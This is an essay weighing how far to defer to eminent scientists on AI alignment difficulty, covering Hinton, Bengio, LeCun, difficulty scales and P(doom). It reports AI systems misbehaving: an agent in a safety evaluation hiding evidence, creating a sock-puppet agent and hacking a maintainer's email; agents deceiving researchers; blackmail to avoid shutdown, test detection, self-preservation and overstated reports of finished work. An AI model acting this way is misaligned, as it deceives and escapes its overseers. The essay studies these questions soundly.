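# How much to defer to eminent scientists on the difficulty of AI alignment

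## What alignment is and what eminent scientists say about it

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The task exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand. They pick a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the system in many small steps until it scores well. A system that scores well usually does what the developers had in mind, but not always.

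In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at the AI company OpenAI, described an early and harmless case. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for getting round it, and they rewarded the program for points. It ended up circling in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, hitting them each time they came back, while it caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The program worked correctly, but the reward the researchers chose didn't match what they wanted it to do.

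Ten years on, the cases involve agents, programs that take actions on their own. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while trying to complete a challenge. A human maintainer stood in the way. The agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The details deserve some caution, because this is a journalist's summary of Christiano's summary of somebody else's test. The case is also less clear than the boat example, because it doesn't show which reward in training produced the behaviour. But both show the same gap between completing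 a task and completing it in a way anybody would accept.

Alignment difficulty is how much new understanding, effort and time it would take to align AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody has such systems to experiment on yet, so there is no established answer, and newspaper readers looking for one mostly find the opinions of famous people.

Eminence is high standing among scientists, as shown by prizes, citations, positions and fame. Expertise is a demonstrable ability to answer questions in a field more accurately than others. Intuition is a judgment reached by recognition or feel, without an argument that others can check step by step. Deference means moving your belief towards another person's because they hold it, rather than because of the reasons they give.

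The Toronto event involved all four. Its host, Geoffrey Hinton, has a Nobel Prize in Physics and more than 800,000 citations, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Christiano is much less famous, but he has written about alignment for more than a decade and developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He told the audience that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Listeners were deferring if they believed this because Hinton was hosting him, but not if they believed it because Christiano's reasoning held up.

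### The three Turing laureates

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They earned it for their work on deep neural networks, the layered webs of adjustable numbers behind today's AI. Journalists call all three "godfathers of AI", but they do not all agree about how hard alignment is.

According to Field, Hinton said in Toronto that for most of his career he had assumed, as his colleagues did, that neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The change became public in 2023, when he left Google (CBS News, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*) to talk about the dangers.

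His argument starts from the difference between being intelligent and "wanting what we want". A more intelligent system does not automatically share human aims. RLHF does not fix this, because training on ratings gets a system to produce answers that people like without guaranteeing anything about the goals behind them. A capable system with almost any goal will then work out subgoals, such as staying in operation, since it can't complete anything once switched off, and taking control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". The people who would have to prevent this are badly placed, like a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

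Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts a thought experiment that Hinton gave to *The Atlantic* in September. Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that the person wanted a better world for people to live in and did not want them killed. Hinton therefore grants that more intelligence would cure misunderstanding, but he doubts that understanding is enough. A system can know what people meant and still put its assigned goal ahead of their well-being, which is how he describes present systems. He supports that description with recent incidents, though it is open to dispute how far one can extrapolate from them to much more capable systems.

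Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is "a significant chance" AI will exterminate mankind. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but are not putting in nearly enough effort. In his view, then, alignment is hard and neglected, but not impossible. On BBC radio in December 2024, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

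*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from CBS News, describes Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. He has changed his mind twice. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says the first change came when ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made him see that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he felt "desperate" and had no notion of how to fix the problem. He attributes his delay in seeing it to motivated cognition, the habit of not letting in thoughts that threaten one's picture of oneself, which he says lasted until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. He later changed his mind again, and Goldman reports that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin".

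His reasons for worry overlap with Hinton's but start from how models are trained, as he explained to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and in doing so they can pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Then they learn to produce outputs that people reward, which teaches them to win approval by any method that works. Companies patch the bad behaviour they find, but leading models can detect tests and behave differently during them. In an interview for the World Economic Forum, he added that developers will want to shut down old systems to install better ones, and that a system that understands this may resist. If it can copy itself onto many computers, nobody can simply switch it off.

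Bengio is hopeful because of a design he calls Scientist AI, which his nonprofit LawZero is developing. A Scientist AI would learn to assign probabilities to claims, whereas current models learn to predict what a person would write next. Most of its training text would be labeled only as something somebody said, and the model would have to explain why they said it. A smaller part, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, would be labeled as fact. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should conclude that those people hold a false belief. Bengio argues that the result would be a predictor with no goals and no preferences about what happens in the world. Developers could use it to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. He has since extended the design so that the predictor could itself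 serve as the basis of an agent.

Bengio says he has mathematical conditions under which the chance of such a system doing harm of its own accord becomes vanishingly small. This is a stronger kind of support than anything else the three laureates offer, since others can check a proof. But it applies only if somebody builds a system that meets the conditions, which would cost billions at full scale. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet published the mathematics, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. Critics think the approach would be less reliable in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter. In Goldman's article, Bengio admits that his optimism is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic risk.

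Bengio's statements from the autumn are consistent with what he said in January, though they sound like a third change of mind. He said humanity is "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026) the day before Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. He believes that a technical solution exists but that the leading companies are not pursuing it, so the headlines from January and November are each misleading on their own. In April he ranked the risk of people using AI to seize power above that of accidental loss of control, because he now sees a way to avoid the latter. His case for acting doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster, since he considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable.

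LeCun has stayed unworried throughout, but reports differ on what he said he had "zero concerns" about. The title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies the phrase to extinction. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the same interview and applies it to the recent incidents with rogue agents, while reporting that LeCun does not worry "at all" about extinction. The difference hardly affects his overall view, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to hold him to a particular claim.

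He blames the incidents on bad containment. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, test environments sealed off from the outside world, but he says "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He thinks the incidents were entirely preventable and that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover of the world science fiction because current systems are not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, they reproduce knowledge people already have. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule over people.

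The point about gradual progress is a real argument about the future, since slow progress would give people time to notice and repair failures while they are still small. The point about current systems concerns only the present, and it looks doubtful even there. Ma mentions that a few weeks before the Seoul event, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. LeCun's best-known line from Seoul was that developing AI is safer than building a jet, given proper safety standards. But Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether anyone knows how to write such standards for very capable AI. LeCun also called Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push. Even if that is true, it would justify discounting what those people say but wouldn't show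 that alignment is easy.

LeCun and Hinton differ most sharply over an event in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun said the agents did exactly what their operators had asked. Hinton similarly says that the operators told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and that they did. But he adds that the agents worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers about it. LeCun sees the fault in the containment, which he thinks a competent engineer can fix, while Hinton sees it in the agents themselves and thinks it gets worse as systems get smarter. Both have spent their careers on neural networks, and an outsider can't use the prize they share to choose between them.

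### Voices from physics, philosophy and psychology

Famous people from other fields have also taken sides. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking wrote in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018) that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of engineers who have nothing against ants but mean to flood land with an anthill on it for a hydroelectric project. This is roughly Hinton's argument about subgoals, though Hawking did no AI research. The example shows how indifference can kill, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely AI systems are to end up indifferent or how hard that would be to prevent.

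David Deutsch, a physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that a true general AI would be a person, because it would create new explanations as people do. People with bad ideas have always been able to do great harm, he says, and the remedy has always been better ideas. He therefore thinks that programming the machine so that it cannot hurt anyone misses the real problem. If he is right, much of alignment research is misconceived, and the work ahead looks more like raising children. But his conclusion depends heavily on his own theory of knowledge, and it does not address a system that is very capable but not a person in his sense.

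The philosopher David Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. His paper *The Singularity* (2010) examines whether machines that design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and what people should do about it. He thinks much depends on an old dispute about whether reason can determine values. If it can't, as a view going back to Hume holds, the outcome depends on the values people build in. A view going back to Kant holds that a sufficiently rational being might arrive at moral values by itself. Chalmers suggests first creating such systems inside a simulated world and watching what they do. But he recognizes that nobody could learn anything from a perfectly sealed world, and that any channel for observing it lets something out. He made this argument sixteen years before LeCun's complaint about shoddy sandboxes, and it applies to any sandbox that people can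 learn from.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist eminent for his research on language, thinks the fear of runaway AI is confused. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and he infers that there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want power. Hinton says nearly the same thing about intelligence and wanting, but he infers that we can't expect a clever machine to want what people want, and he thinks power will be useful to it whatever it wants. Pinker also finds it absurd that a system could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet too dim to understand an instruction. That is a good reply to stories about AI misunderstanding its instructions, which Hinton has also given up, but it doesn't address a system that understands its instructions and does something else.

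All four of these texts are older than ChatGPT, and it was after ChatGPT that both Hinton and Bengio became alarmed.

| Person | Eminent for | Work on alignment | View | What the statements offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural networks | Co-founded a safety foundation; not his main research | Unsolved, and too little effort going in | Argument; 10–20% for extinction (2024) |
| Bengio | Neural networks | Yes, his main research now | Solvable, but companies are on the wrong path | Argument and mathematics; 1% as a threshold, not an estimate |
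| LeCun | Neural networks | Not his main research | Ordinary engineering and good standards will do | Some argument, some bare verdicts |
| Hawking | Cosmology | None | Serious danger | Argument by analogy |
| Deutsch | Quantum computing | None | The wrong problem | Argument from a theory of knowledge |
| Chalmers | Philosophy of mind | A long paper on superintelligent machines | Open; calls for precautions | Argument |
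| Pinker | Psychology of language | None | The fear is confused | Argument |

The table includes famous people from both sides, and a different choice of names would change the tally, so it shouldn't be read as a poll. Even these seven fit badly into the two camps newspapers often use, as in the title of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Bengio is among the most alarmed of them and also the most confident that a technical fix exists, while Deutsch belongs to neither camp.

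Most people who come across these statements will neither analyze what each one claims nor weigh them against each other. They can't tell whether an AI with a harmless goal would really try to seize control, or whether Bengio's conditions could hold in a system that anyone could build, but they can see that the scientists have won prizes. Three winners of the same prize, for the same work, give three different answers, so the prize can't settle the question. Yet it would be strange if forty years of work on neural networks counted for nothing. It remains to decide how much weight these scientists' views should get.

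## What a claim that alignment is hard or easy asserts

Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Journalists could fairly quote him for either claim, because his answer depends on the system. He thinks simple interventions work well on present models, while aligning a superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult". But he thinks that instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, people only have to build an AI that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust to do it, which he considers much easier.

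To weigh a scientist's opinion that alignment is hard, a listener needs to know what the scientist means. The scientist may mean that current methods fail on current models, that they will fail on much more capable ones, that failures will be hard to detect, that there will be too little time to solve the problem, or that it has no solution. Many researchers hold some of these views and reject the others.

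### What "hard" can mean

Leike's evidence about current models comes from automated audits. An AI auditor puts a model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, and another model grades the result. By this measure Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and agentic misalignment (blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, for example) fell to roughly zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, looked instead at how models do everyday work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he reports that they oversell what they have done, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Both can be right, since a model that never blackmails anyone may still misreport whether its code works.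 Both wrote before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Much more capable systems could cause trouble even if current models behaved perfectly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, took this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried. People correct today's models by reading what they did and judging whether it was acceptable. Once a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow, they no longer have reliable judgments to train it on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

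*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an essay from March 2026, uses separate names for the two problems so that nobody mistakes a friendlier Claude for progress towards safe superintelligence. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't imply that current models teach us nothing about later ones. An Alignment Forum commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* objected that today's systems do bear on the difficult part, because they show that a system can be intelligent without being a ruthless optimizer.

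A system can score well in training for bad reasons, and Hubinger grants that researchers have already seen this happen. So far the cases have been easy to spot because the models wrote out their reasoning or misbehaved openly. He expects detection to get harder, partly because stronger models can imitate a superintelligent AI well. Training selects against this imitation in weak models because they do it badly, but that pressure may not apply once a model does it well. If the AI being imitated is misaligned, the imitation may include hiding the misalignment.

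Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about which scenario we are in. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He sees no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so developers can use some models to monitor others, and he calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He adds that if models do become schemers, even measuring their alignment will be hard.

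Whether there is enough time to solve alignment depends on how fast AI advances as well as on how hard the problem is. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Leike also expects gradual change, but he warns that AI has begun to automate AI research, so people might not have long to work out how to align a superintelligence. If he is right about the pace, even a moderately difficult problem could go unsolved.

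The claim that alignment has no solution comes in two versions. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, nobody can dictate values to a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes the milder claim that alignment is like geopolitical stability, which people have to keep working at and which no single paper will ever "solve". Someone who holds the milder view might call alignment unsolvable and still expect things to go well.

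A claim about how hard alignment is also depends on what counts as success. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, once thought of a solution as an AI that people would happily give almost any amount of power. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* he rejects that standard and asks, among other things, that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent systems. Two researchers could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether alignment is hard because one has a higher standard in mind.

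### From steam engines to the impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram that many people in the field use to compare their views on how hard alignment is. It has five marks along a line: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. Apollo refers to the programme that put people on the Moon, and P vs. NP to the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. That question had been open for half a century when Olah drew the diagram. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) offers a finer scale, but Hubinger uses Olah's.

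Hubinger's estimate of the difficulty depends on what kind of failure developers will have to fix. If they only need to train away easily detected faults, he places alignment at the trivial or steam-engine end of the scale and expects them to manage. He thinks the evidence hasn't ruled out Apollo-level difficulty. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, though he says it could come close.

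Hubinger calls alignment hard and unsolved, but early in 2024 he thought each of three possible sources of catastrophic misalignment was unlikely to produce it. He gave a 5 to 10% chance that learning to predict text would do so by itself, and has since cut this to 1 to 5%. He gave 10 to 15% to later training bringing out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave 20 to 25% to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps with almost any goal. If the three were independent, his 2024 estimates put the chance that at least one would prove catastrophic at about 32 to 43%, which makes it more likely than not that none would.

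*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from spring 2026 on the forum LessWrong, tries to turn the marks into amounts of work. The author had AI models estimate the person-years behind each one:

| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P vs. NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
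| Alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The estimates are loose, and the models gave different ones for alignment, but they suggest that "harder" changes meaning along the scale. P vs. NP ranks as harder than Apollo, although people have put only about a thousandth as much work into it. Up to Apollo, "harder" means more work, which a government can pay for, but after that it means waiting for an idea that nobody has had, and money might not help much with that.

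The author thinks alignment is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that it is 10 to 20% done. If progress is proportional to effort, this implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, so even a fairly precise-sounding place on the difficulty scale leaves the amount of work very uncertain. Despite this middling view of the difficulty, the author thinks the work will very likely not be finished in time.

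Most of the other researchers don't pick a point on the scale, but their views place them roughly. Garriga-Alonso is near the steam engine. Barak expects many rounds of experiment and denies that alignment is missing "one clever idea", which counts against placing him at P vs. NP. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much further toward the hard end. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* he attributes his pessimism to years of looking for solutions and "coming up empty-handed". He doesn't accept that current models are aligned at all, and thinks they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

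Person-years may also be the wrong unit if AI does much of the work. Leike's plan depends on AI doing so. He argues that people can check a human-level automated researcher because alignment research is their own field, and that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, such a system could too. Hubinger supports the plan but points out that people must first align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems. Barak denies that current alignment is good enough to let AI take over the work from here. This disagreement matters more than the choice between steam engines and rockets because it concerns how much of the problem people have to solve themselves.

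### Why P(doom) is not a measure of difficulty

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is tempting to read a high figure as "alignment is hard" and a low one as "alignment is easy". But a catastrophe from misaligned AI requires several things to happen, and alignment difficulty bears directly on only some of them. One simple version has four factors:

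P(doom) = P(built) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(not caught in time, if misaligned) × P(catastrophe, if not caught)

Each factor assumes that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose two scientists fill them in like this:

| Factor | Scientist A | Scientist B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build powerful agents | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The agents are misaligned despite efforts to align them | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Nobody catches this in time | 0.5 | 1.0 |
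| Catastrophe follows | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **P(doom)** | **4.5%** | **4.5%** |
| P(doom) if developers do build them | 5% | 45% |

A and B disagree about how hard alignment is, though a newspaper would report that they agree because both give an estimate of 4.5%. A thinks alignment is fairly easy, while B thinks it is very hard and is calm only because B doesn't expect anyone to build the agents. If both become convinced that the agents are coming, A's estimate rises to 5% and B's to 45%. Anyone reassured by B's low number would have been relying, perhaps unknowingly, on a forecast about what technology will be built.

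*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, the product of six probabilities (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Only the third probability, 0.4, is directly about difficulty. It is his probability that building agents that won't seek power over people in any situation they actually meet will be much harder than building agents that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. He expects it to be very difficult to build an agent that would never seek such power in any possible situation. He can therefore be quoted both as saying that alignment is very difficult and as giving 40% to the premise about difficulty.

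Even the misalignment factor in the simple version doesn't measure difficulty alone, because it also depends on how hard people try. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent professor of AI, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Difficulty is how much effort it takes to lower the factor, which a single number can't measure.

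The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misalignment. Harms objected that this is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't revise their view of the world enough after assuming that each stage has gone badly, they leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely. Multiplying can also make disaster look too likely. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year sounds reassuring, but someone who gives that estimate for each of the next hundred years is implying a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

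To check whether using six premises had skewed his estimate, Carlsmith reran his argument with three and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six by then. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure "much too low". Writing down the factors is useful for finding out where people disagree, but their product deserves much less trust.

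Harms also complains that a single number hides too much. Bentham's Bulldog's 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. If people's P(doom) is low because they expect a ban, and that low figure persuades everyone that no ban is necessary, the estimate no longer holds. Bentham's Bulldog also puts the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment. A reader who saw only a combined figure of roughly 10% would probably take him for a pessimist about alignment, yet he gives a 91% chance that alignment works out, either by default or through better methods.

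### Reading actual statements

Some of the reassurance from eminent scientists is about factors other than the difficulty of alignment. LeCun's points about weak current systems and gradual progress concern whether dangerous agents exist yet and whether people will catch problems in time. Both points could be true even if alignment is very hard. Bengio's optimism is more relevant, but it is about Scientist AI, so quoting him to show that today's systems will be easy to align reverses his meaning.

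Scientists can also be alarmed about AI without thinking alignment is hard. Barak's worst news is that society isn't preparing for AI's use in biology and hacking or for its effects on jobs and democracy. He would have reason to worry about most of that even if every model did exactly what its user wanted. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that figure by itself doesn't show how much of the danger comes from misalignment. Even an easy alignment problem can be dangerous if a developer skips the work to release before its competitors.

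In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gave a more helpful estimate than most because he made clear that it didn't rely on future research. According to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40 to 50% to between 5 and 8%, even if alignment research gets no further. Because this is an estimate of extinction, it doesn't separate the chance that systems are misaligned from the chance that people survive misalignment.

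When someone claims that alignment is hard or easy, a reader can ask which systems they mean, by when, with how much effort, and judged by what test. Leike's essay covers most of these points. He distinguishes present models, an automated researcher and superintelligence, describes the work that remains, and names the audits he relies on, but he gives no date. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years has a date and a clear outcome, but the estimate doesn't specify how much effort he assumes or how much of the risk he attributes to alignment being difficult. LeCun's comparison with building a jet doesn't include a way to check that a system smarter than its inspectors had met the safety standards.

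## What scientific eminence measures

Suppose a famous scientist makes clear which AI systems they mean, by when and judged by what test, and says that aligning them will be hard. A listener who can't follow the reasoning still has to decide whether the scientist's standing is a reason to believe it. The argument that it is goes like this:

1. Eminent scientists reason unusually well.
2. Good reasoning improves judgment on any question.
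3. So eminent scientists' verdict on alignment is better than most.

"Better than most" could mean better than a random member of the public, which is easy to accept for Hinton or LeCun but doesn't help much. It could also mean better than a less famous researcher who knows the subject equally well. A listener needs this stronger claim to justify siding with Hinton when he disagrees with such a researcher, and it holds only if eminence predicts accuracy among people who already know the field.

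### How scientists become eminent

The first premise goes back at least to Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people of high ability become eminent whatever obstacles society puts in their way, and that social advantages can't make a man of moderate ability eminent (recounted in Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016). If he was right, eminence would be close to a pure measure of ability. His evidence was that eminence runs in families, but families pass on money and connections as well as talent.

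*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an author's name can affect peer review. In this experiment, a finance journal sent reviewers the same manuscript under different names. Two of the experimenters had written it together: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. The journal invited about 3,300 researchers and got 534 reports. The main comparison uses 313 of these, from reviewers whose invitation named no author and whose manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

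| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65.4% | 9.9% |

It can be reasonable to use a name as evidence, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average. But these reviewers could read the whole paper, and they still rated the same data as better support for its conclusions when they saw Smith's name. A newspaper reader who sees one sentence from a laureate has far less information besides the name to judge it by.

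The sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. So eminence partly measures earlier eminence. The effect doesn't explain how scientists became eminent in the first place, which for prizewinners usually took a real discovery.

Prizes distort the picture in a different way, because committees reward a scientist's largest success and don't subtract the failures. The largest successes often come from betting against the majority, since an idea that everyone believes in already has many people working on it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks through years when most AI researchers considered the approach a dead end.

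Suppose 1,000 equally able scientists each come across 20 ideas in their careers that most scientists reject and that each have a 5% chance of being right. A hundred of them are stubborn and back all 20, while the other 900 are cautious and back one. Anyone who backs at least one correct idea wins a prize. A stubborn scientist wins with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a cautious one with probability 5%.

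| | Stubborn | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scientists | 100 | 900 |
| Expected prizewinners | 64 | 45 |
| Average number of wrong bets per scientist | 19 | 0.95 |

Stubborn scientists are a tenth of the scientists but 59% of the winners. The same stubbornness led 36 others to back 20 wrong ideas and get nothing, and the public hears from the winners but never from them.

A related formal model, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, shows that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh evidence well seldom predict one, while people who overreact to weak signals predict them often and are occasionally right. Denrell and Fang's laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts fit the model. Denrell (2013) describes the professional data, quarterly forecasts of interest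 rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*, in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose contrarian predictions had come true once or twice got a reputation as sages, though they were wrong more often than not.

The effect is probably weaker among laureates than in my example, which left out skill. A discovery takes years of competent work, and other scientists check it.

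Stubbornness is useful in research, where one success can make up for many failures, but it is less useful to a listener who wants to know how likely something is. It also doesn't help that listener decide which laureate to discount. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about the danger of AI, which stubborn people don't usually do, but that doesn't make their new view right.

### The Nobel disease

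The second premise, that good reasoning improves judgment on any question, assumes that people who can reason well will do so. In a well-known puzzle described in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people, including many MIT students, answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most people can work through all the possibilities in a problem when told to, but the tendency to do so unprompted is only weakly correlated with intelligence. Reasoning also requires knowledge, and Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one field carries over little to others.

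People who distrust laureates often mention the "Nobel disease", the supposed tendency of Nobel prizewinners to adopt very dubious ideas. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) collects cases, including Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize in 1954 and later became convinced that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and cure cancer. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who took 10,000 milligrams a day lived three to four times as long as 1,000 other patients at the same hospital. But they hadn't matched the two groups by age or cancer stage. Three double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no benefit, and Pauling dismissed them.

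Lilienfeld and colleagues describe seven laureates in detail and list 14 more, which is about 3% of the more than 600 people who had won a Nobel prize in the sciences by then. The true share of laureates with strange beliefs is unknown, because nobody examined the others in the same way. Some of the listed cases are also mild, such as J. J. Thomson's membership of the Society for Psychical Research. Most importantly, we have no comparable figure for ordinary scientists, whose strange beliefs seldom get into print. Lilienfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether laureates are more prone to such ideas than other scientists.

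The cases show that scientists of great ability can be stubbornly wrong, so the second premise is false if it allows no exceptions. They don't show whether laureates do better on average, and they give no reason to trust a laureate less than a colleague without a prize.

### Status and test scores

Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by measuring experts' status and then checking their answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) did this in *Expert Status and Performance*, with 123 experts in health, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants briefly described their training and experience. Each then privately rated everyone, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

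The participants then answered five to ten factual questions, with true values taken from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases. For each question, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. To score the best guesses, Burgman and colleagues put every question on a common scale and averaged the logarithm of the ratio between guess and truth, so a single wild guess couldn't dominate the result. A perfect score was 0.

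Participants agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings at 0.68 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement), even in workshops where most had just met. Status also correlated with years of experience in all six workshops, but it had little to do with accuracy. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 on the first answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 on the second, given after participants saw and usually discussed each other's estimates. None of these correlations between status and error was statistically significant.

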